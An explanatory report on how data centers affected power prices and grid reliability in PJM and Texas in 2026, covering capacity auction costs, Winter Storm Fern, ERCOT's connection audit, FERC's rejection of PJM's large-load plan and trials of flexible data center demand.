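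A 13 percent share of load can cause 38 percent of the cost because extra demand raises the price of everyone's capacity. Take an invented grid whose other customers need 120 GW and whose data centers need 15 GW:

| | Without data centers | With data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 120 GW | 135 GW |
| Price per MW-day | $150 | $325 |
| Cost to other customers, per day | $18.0 million | $39.0 million |
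| Cost to data centers, per day | None | $4.9 million |

The data centers add $25.9 million a day to capacity costs but pay only $4.9 million of that. The other customers pay $21 million a day more for the same capacity.

Data centers pay for capacity like other customers, so Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, overstated the case when he told Industrial Info Resources that the cost is "not something the data centers are actually paying themselves". If data centers pay in proportion to their 13 percent of load, they will cover about $2.1 billion of the $6.3 billion, assuming they all open. Any that don't open will pay nothing, even though including them in the forecast raises the price.

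The forecast for the current year looks reasonable. It included 12.0 GW of data centers, and an estimated 10 to 11 GW were running in July. The forecasts for later years are more doubtful, because PJM's utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads since the July auction. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6.8 GW to cover the shortfall, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it may need as little as 0.63 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). This suggests much of the shortage behind the 2028/29 price came from data centers that utilities no longer expect on the same schedule.

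Customers have paid only part of the $29.4 billion, because two of the four delivery years have not begun. The true effect could also be smaller than this estimate, because the method assumes the same supply of power plants with or without the data centers. Without them, lower prices would probably have led more old plants to close, which would have pushed the price back up. The monitor itself says that data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs.

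However, the cap hides part of the effect, because more data centers cannot raise the price once it has reached the cap. This may be why their share was only 38 percent in the latest auction, compared with 49 percent in the previous three, even though the forecast included more data centers than ever.

Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. According to Utility Dive, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers, but Bowring considers such protection impossible under PJM's current rules. Canary Media reports that the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposes mandatory measures and joined governors and utilities in backing a plan to encourage data centers to find their own capacity. The monitor calls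 that plan unenforceable.

In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### The 76 percent rise in early 2026

PJM's wholesale power cost was about 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Data centers appear in the title of *Datacenters slurping juice help drive 75% jump in PJM power prices*, but winter weather mattered much more. Most of the increase came in January and February, for which Monitoring Analytics (2026) gives these costs per megawatt-hour:

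| | Jan.–Feb. 2025 | Jan.–Feb. 2026 | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $61.08 | $122.11 | 80 percent |
| Capacity | $3.40 | $16.66 | 17 percent |
| Transmission | $16.81 | $17.74 | 1 percent |
| Other | $1.58 | $2.43 | 1 percent |
| **Total** | **$82.88** | **$158.94** | |

Even if data centers had caused the entire rise in capacity costs, that would explain only 17 percent of the increase in those two months.

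Winter Storm Fern, in late January, was the main reason for the rest. The total cost averaged $191.00 in January and fell to $85.12 by March. Gas plants bought about 82 billion cubic feet of gas from January 24 to 31, but only 24 percent of it before the storm. They bought most of the remainder a day ahead, after cold weather had made gas expensive.

The average real-time energy price rose by $20.79 in the first half of the year, to $72.54. The monitor attributes the largest share of that increase, 45 percent, to penalty prices for overloaded transmission lines and 35 percent to fuel and other supplies. Gas alone accounts for 21 percent of the increase.

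A penalty price applies when a line has reached its limit and no power plant can relieve it. PJM may then let the flow exceed the limit for a while, and its software adds a charge of up to $2,000 per megawatt-hour to the cost of using the line. PJM often enters a limit into the software that is about 5 percent below the real one. If a line can carry 1,000 MW and PJM enters 950, a flow of 970 MW triggers the penalty even though the line is not overloaded.

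The monitor thinks PJM is wrong to apply the penalty in about 94 percent of the cases where it has lowered the limit this way. A lower limit gives dispatchers a margin for error, but the penalties added $6.0 billion to the cost of power in the first half of 2026, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier.

Data centers also have some influence on these prices. Most of the overloads on the largest lines occurred during the winter storm, but on May 26 lines in Northern Virginia's data center alley exceeded their limits for several hours. The monitor attributes $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the total cost from January through July, to data centers. Utility Dive points out that this figure covers only the capacity market. It could be too low, because the monitor has not estimated how much data centers add to energy or transmission costs. Over the same seven months, the total cost rose by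 $36.96, from $79.57 to $116.53, so capacity costs due to data centers account for at most 28 percent of the increase.

### What households paid

*Electric bills hit new highs across Ohio, state data shows* (Zuckerman, 2026) reported in early August that July bills would probably be the highest ever for millions of Ohioans, with the average in Columbus near $200.

These figures are bills, so they reflect both higher rates and higher use. Suppose a household pays 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a mild July, for a bill of $180. If it uses 1,200 in a hot July, it pays $216 at the same rate. If the rate has also gone up by 5 percent, it pays $227. In this example, the extra air conditioning adds $36 to the bill, more than three times the $11 added by the higher rate.

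Rates were already rising before the summer. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report found that they had risen faster than inflation, and that over five years regulators had approved 64 percent of the money utilities requested (Martucci, 2026, *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher*). In June, CBS News reported a projection that electricity costs from June through September would reach a record high (*Electricity costs expected to hit record high this summer, new analysis finds*, 2026), and the July bills were consistent with it.

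Federal forecasters expected wholesale power prices to fall 8 percent nationally over the summer. Mark Wolfe, who heads an association of state energy assistance directors, doubted that families would save much, given the heat (Walton, 2026, *US wholesale power prices to decline 8% this summer*). In PJM, however, the average real-time price for July rose by more than 70 percent.

*What's behind your eye-popping power bill?* (Sadasivam and Aldern, February 2026) compared regions and concluded that data centers were probably not yet to blame for high bills. This is compatible with the monitor's estimate, because that estimate covers only PJM and one part of the bill. At $10.48 per megawatt-hour, data centers would add about $10 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 5 percent of a $200 bill. Federal orders that keep old plants open cost Midwestern customers far less,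 a little over $1 a month for the largest plant.

PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029 at between $325 and $334. The capacity part of a bill should therefore change little for about two and a half years, unless PJM adds the cost of its special purchase. If bills in the region keep rising quickly before then, the causes will mostly be energy prices, the cost of power lines and the weather.

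## New conditions for connecting data centers in Texas and PJM

In 2026, officials in Texas and PJM tried to set stricter terms for new data centers, but much of this work was unfinished by early December. Texas stopped connecting large data centers on August 3 so that ERCOT could audit them first. PJM wanted to connect new data centers quickly and, in a shortage, cut power first to those that had not brought their own power supply. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9.

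### Texas, from Senate Bill 6 to the August pause

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. According to the law firm Troutman, their operators must tell ERCOT about their backup generators and may have to cut their power use in a grid emergency.

In June 2026, ERCOT also won approval for a new way of studying connection requests, called Batch Zero. It had studied requests one at a time, which can miss conflicts between them. If a line has 600 MW to spare and two developers each want 400 MW nearby, each project passes when ERCOT studies it alone, but the line cannot serve both. In a batch study, ERCOT looks at all the projects together and plans the lines they need as a group.

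On June 10, Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's Public Utility Commission to make data centers pay for all the lines, substations and upgrades they need, so that households would not have to. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) lists several steps that followed, including rules to stop large data centers from diverting existing power plants' output from the grid. But the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, told Abbott on July 17 that broader regulation would require new legislation.

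Abbott's second directive, on August 3, halted connections. It requires an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any more can move forward, and the state must refuse to connect projects that do not comply. Developers have to disclose:

- tax breaks and other public money
- electricity use and plans for on-site generation
- water use and cooling technology
- measures to limit noise, light and traffic
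- who owns and controls the project

Most of the audit has little to do with whether the grid can serve a data center. The Batch Zero study was meant to determine this, but ERCOT suspended it the same day. The audit may still help planners, because ERCOT is also checking whether developers are ready to build, as Weber (2026) reports in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*.

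### Why much of the 474 GW may never be built

In his August letter, Abbott wrote that ERCOT had requests to connect more than 474 GW of new load, about 90 percent of it from data centers. That is over five times the July 22 record and far more than the peak of about 175 GW that ERCOT's chief executive thought possible by 2032.

Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) cites experts who think a substantial part of the total is speculative or duplicated. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus may ask for power at three sites and build at whichever gets it first, so the requests total 1,500 MW. Others may ask for power before they have a tenant or financing. The figures shrink quickly for projects closer to completion:

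| Group in Texas | Load |
|---|---|
| All connection requests | 474 GW |
| Projects in the Batch Zero audit | About 200 GW |
| Data center load the audit could delay | 49.8 GW |
| 17 large loads scheduled to connect in late 2026 | 6.6 GW |
| Actual use by approved large loads, July 2026 | Up to 4.4 GW |

The 200 GW figure comes from ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Spread over 250 to 300 projects, it would average roughly 670 to 800 MW each, so many of these requests are probably speculative too. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) attributes the 49.8 GW estimate to the research firm BNEF. Even the 6.6 GW would take about five years to reach full demand.

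Draft state rules in Texas would have discouraged speculative requests by making it expensive to withdraw from the queue. A developer who withdrew would have paid the utility's costs and then received only 20 percent of the remaining deposit, according to the law firm Foley in *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*. If $10 million remained after costs, the developer would have lost $8 million of it. The rules would also have given developers who had already paid a reason to stay in the queue.

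On September 18, the commission adopted a softer version of its connection standards. It dropped a nonrefundable fee and gave developers more time to meet construction milestones, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The extra time helps developers with real projects but also those who are only holding a place in the queue, so the audit becomes more important for filtering them out.

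### What the pause leaves out

Abbott's directive refers to all data centers, but the pause that ERCOT (2026) described to regulators covers only data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more. ERCOT stopped approving these sites to start drawing power. Sites of 25 MW or more, however, have to answer questions about their effect on the surrounding community.

In April, utilities expected 157 medium-sized data centers and cryptocurrency sites to connect eventually. Their combined load would be almost 8.8 GW, more than that of the 17 large sites at the front of the queue.

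The pause also does not reduce electricity use at existing data centers. Foley adds that the pause may not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso, where Meta is building a data center. Data centers that generate their own power and have no grid connection also generally fall outside ERCOT's process, although they may have to register with the state.

The delay also affects large electricity users other than data centers. They account for about a tenth of the projects in Batch Zero and have to wait for the same study.

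### The audit in early December

ERCOT plans to file its audit report on December 10, a week before the commission's December meeting. Grid officials expected the first group of large data centers to wait until at least mid-December, Inside Climate News reports in *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

ERCOT continued some preparation for the Batch Zero study, and on September 3 it told utilities which projects it had included, subject to verification and other conditions, according to its notice *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). But it had already told regulators that it would miss the study's April 9, 2027, deadline, and it had no new date.

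The state legislature meets in January 2027, and an analyst at Jefferies thinks the session could cause further delay. Abbott wants lawmakers to require reports on electricity and water use and to repeal some tax exemptions. DLA Piper cites a projection that the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers will cost $3.3 billion in 2028–29, up from $14.6 million in 2014–15.

Developers' strongest argument against the pause is that it delays financed projects along with speculative ones. BNEF estimated that it could cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $300,000 for each megawatt delayed. But the state has a good reason to check projects first, because other customers may have to pay for lines that utilities build for data centers that never open.

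The developer Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara promised to follow Abbott's standards, and power companies endorsed the batch process (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Meeting known conditions is probably cheaper for a developer with a tenant waiting than an open-ended delay.

### PJM's plan to connect first and cut first

In Texas, a single state commission oversees the grid operator. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and those states decide which customers their utilities must serve. This division of authority shaped every PJM proposal.

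PJM's market monitor wanted large users to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. According to RTO Insider, the monitor filed a complaint with FERC in November 2025, arguing that PJM must serve all customers reliably and that connecting data centers without enough supply would make service less reliable for everyone else. According to the New York reliability council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), FERC unanimously denied the complaint because the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unjust or that PJM was breaking them.

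PJM took the opposite approach, often called "connect and manage". A new data center could connect before there was enough generation to supply it, but it would have to accept power cuts during shortages. It could avoid these cuts if it contracted for new generation or storage, or was covered by PJM's emergency purchase of new supply.

To apply the rule, PJM would need to know which large users had supply. In July it proposed a register of these users, which Aton (2026) covers in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

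According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM would assign a reduction to each affected zone, and the states and local utilities would decide how to apply it to individual customers.

Take an invented zone with 2,000 MW of new data centers. Those with 1,200 MW of the load have paid for new power plants, and the other 800 MW have no supply of their own. On a hot evening, the zone is 500 MW short:

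1. PJM tells the zone's utilities to reduce load by 500 MW.
2. The utilities apply the state's method for sharing the cut. If it treats all uncovered data centers equally, each has to reduce its use by about 63 percent.
3. Those data centers slow their computers, use batteries or start their own generators.
4. The covered data centers, along with homes and shops, keep full power.

If the zone were 1,000 MW short, cutting all 800 MW would still leave a 200 MW gap, and PJM would need other emergency measures. Unlike a backup generation order, the plan would not depend on the Energy Secretary declaring an emergency, and data centers would know the terms before they connected.

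PJM had left the choice of customers to the states for legal reasons. In 2025 it dropped a similar plan after data center groups and others warned of court challenges. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Canary Media that the new version was "not too far off from where they started".

On October 9, FERC rejected most of the revised plan, finding that it still intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate unfairly between customers, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. It also rejected the terms for data centers that bring their own power supply. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), FERC accepted only two small parts of the plan.

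FERC has now rejected both a rule that would make data centers wait for supply and one that would cut them off first. That leaves decisions about cuts largely to the states, and 13 of them could adopt different rules or none. A data center in Virginia could then keep full power while one in Maryland had to reduce its use, even if the same overloaded lines served both.

### The emergency purchase of new power plants

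PJM also planned a separate "backstop" purchase of new supply to cover the 6.8 GW shortfall in its July capacity auction. PJM's members advanced the plan around the time of the July 2 peak, and its board hoped to hold the backstop auction in September, according to *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan* (Howland, 2026).

PJM had planned to accept auction offers from September 30 to October 21. But FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

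A power plant may outlast the demand that justified it. Suppose PJM guarantees a new plant $300 million a year to serve three equally large data centers, and the plant earns $200 million of that from selling power. The data centers split the remaining $100 million, paying about $33 million each. If one of them never opens, the other two have to pay $50 million each, or households have to cover its share.

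The much smaller purchase that analysts expected by November would put less money at risk, but it relies on lower load forecasts that could also be wrong. If PJM buys too little and the data centers open anyway, there won't be enough time to build a plant before the next summer.

PJM has also created a fast track for large power plants that are nearly ready to build. According to FERC's order on the plan (2026), PJM can consider up to ten requests a year, and a project must be able to start running within about three years. By mid-November, PJM had accepted four. None of this would have helped in 2026, and most of the plants will probably not be ready for the summer of 2027 either.

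*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported on November 17 that PJM wanted to change the normal process by studying new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. This newest proposal would let planners see whether a data center and a plant would relieve or overload the same lines, but it would not determine who loses power first in a shortage.

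At the start of December, PJM had a working fast track for power plants, a delayed purchase of new supply and a proposal for joint studies. It still had no approved rule for cutting power to new data centers before other customers.

### Who should wait, and who should pay

The law favors data center companies for now. They argued that PJM could not set the terms on which a state's customers receive power, and FERC largely agreed. It is also not obviously fair to cut power only to a new data center when an old factory may buy the same capacity and place the same load on the grid in the same hour.

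The best argument for cutting a new data center's power before an existing factory's is that PJM planned its supply with the factory's demand already there. If 800 MW of new load arrives without new generation and everyone shares the shortage equally, existing customers get less reliable service because of someone else's decision to build. Data centers are also better prepared for a cut than most customers, since many have generators and batteries. The practical case for cutting them first is therefore fairly strong, whatever its legal problems.

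Utilities are concerned that they would have to carry out the cuts and answer to state regulators for them, and that they could end up collecting money for power plants after the data centers had left. The consulting firm ICF thinks PJM's revised purchase plan reduces the risk to utilities, Howland reports.

In June, FERC ordered PJM to justify or change its rules for large loads. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not address who would pay for upgrades to the wider transmission network, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. A data center can pay for its own connection and still require larger lines hundreds of miles away. If PJM spreads the cost of those lines across all customers, data centers will pay only part of the cost of serving them, despite promises that they will "pay their own way."

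The federal government wants faster connections and protection for other customers. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to speed up large connections and argued that FERC had authority over those made directly to the interstate transmission system, according to the law firm White & Case. A year later, the department asked for PJM to track whether each data center opens, shrinks, falls behind schedule or drops out. The costs of new plants could then go to the customers responsible for them, Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

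Tracking would make it easier to see who caused a cost, but recovering money from a developer that has gone out of business would require a deposit or a long contract. Texas had similar aims when it drafted its refund rules, which shows how hard it is to protect other customers without driving away serious projects.

### Data centers that lower their use on request

Some of these disputes would matter less if data centers could reduce their power use without stopping work. In May 2025, the software company Emerald AI tested this in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, Salt River Project. The trial was part of a program led by EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities.

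*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a test on a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center. Software sorted the computing jobs by how much delay they could tolerate, then slowed or paused the flexible ones. Without batteries or new hardware, the cluster cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours during a period of high demand and still met its performance targets.

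The cluster was tiny by grid standards. It would draw about 300 kilowatts, assuming a little over 1 kilowatt per chip including the rest of the server, and the cut would be under 100 kilowatts. The trial shows that the method works on real equipment, but it doesn't show that a company could do the same across hundreds of megawatts with paying customers.

Google reported in 2025 that it had worked with a utility in Omaha, Nebraska, to reduce the power used for machine learning during three grid events in 2024.

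Texas's Batch Zero framework gives large users another way to connect if they agree to let ERCOT curtail them when local lines are overloaded. Large users already cut their demand to lower their transmission charges, which shows that they will respond if they save enough money. But many of the users making these cuts are probably bitcoin miners, which can stop at a lower cost than most data centers.

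### What flexibility could have done on July 2

On July 2, PJM's data centers were drawing an estimated 10 to 11 GW. If all of them had matched the Phoenix result, load would have fallen by 2.5 to 2.8 GW, which is too little to have replaced PJM's other emergency measures. PJM expected 6.1 GW from demand response alone, and outages had grown by 3.5 GW since the day before.

They could have made a bigger difference in the Dominion zone. A 25 percent cut there would have been about 1.6 GW, four times the output of Wagner Unit 4, and would have reduced load on the receiving side of the overloaded lines. PJM might then have avoided the backup generator warning, although that also depends on which lines were full and where the data centers were.

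The timing of such cuts would have fit PJM's needs better than their size. PJM's backup generator warning lasted 2 hours and 48 minutes, slightly less than the cut in Phoenix. But the first demand response customers had to hold their cuts for eight hours, and net load kept rising after sunset. Data centers would have had to take turns to cover the whole period, which would have made the reduction at any moment smaller.

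The 25 percent figure is also optimistic for a whole fleet of data centers. A company can delay training an AI model for a few hours, but not a payment, a video call or access to a hospital's records. Some data centers may already have been enrolled in demand response, so part of their reduction would not have been new.

Data centers do have one advantage over many demand response customers because their normal load is nearly constant. If a data center that always draws 200 MW drops to 150 MW, PJM and its market monitor have much less room to dispute the size of the reduction than they do with a shop or factory.

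PJM's rejected plan would not have secured any of these cuts on July 2, even if it had been in force, because it covered only new data centers. Unless the data centers already running in Northern Virginia had volunteered, PJM would still have needed the federal order to move them onto their generators.
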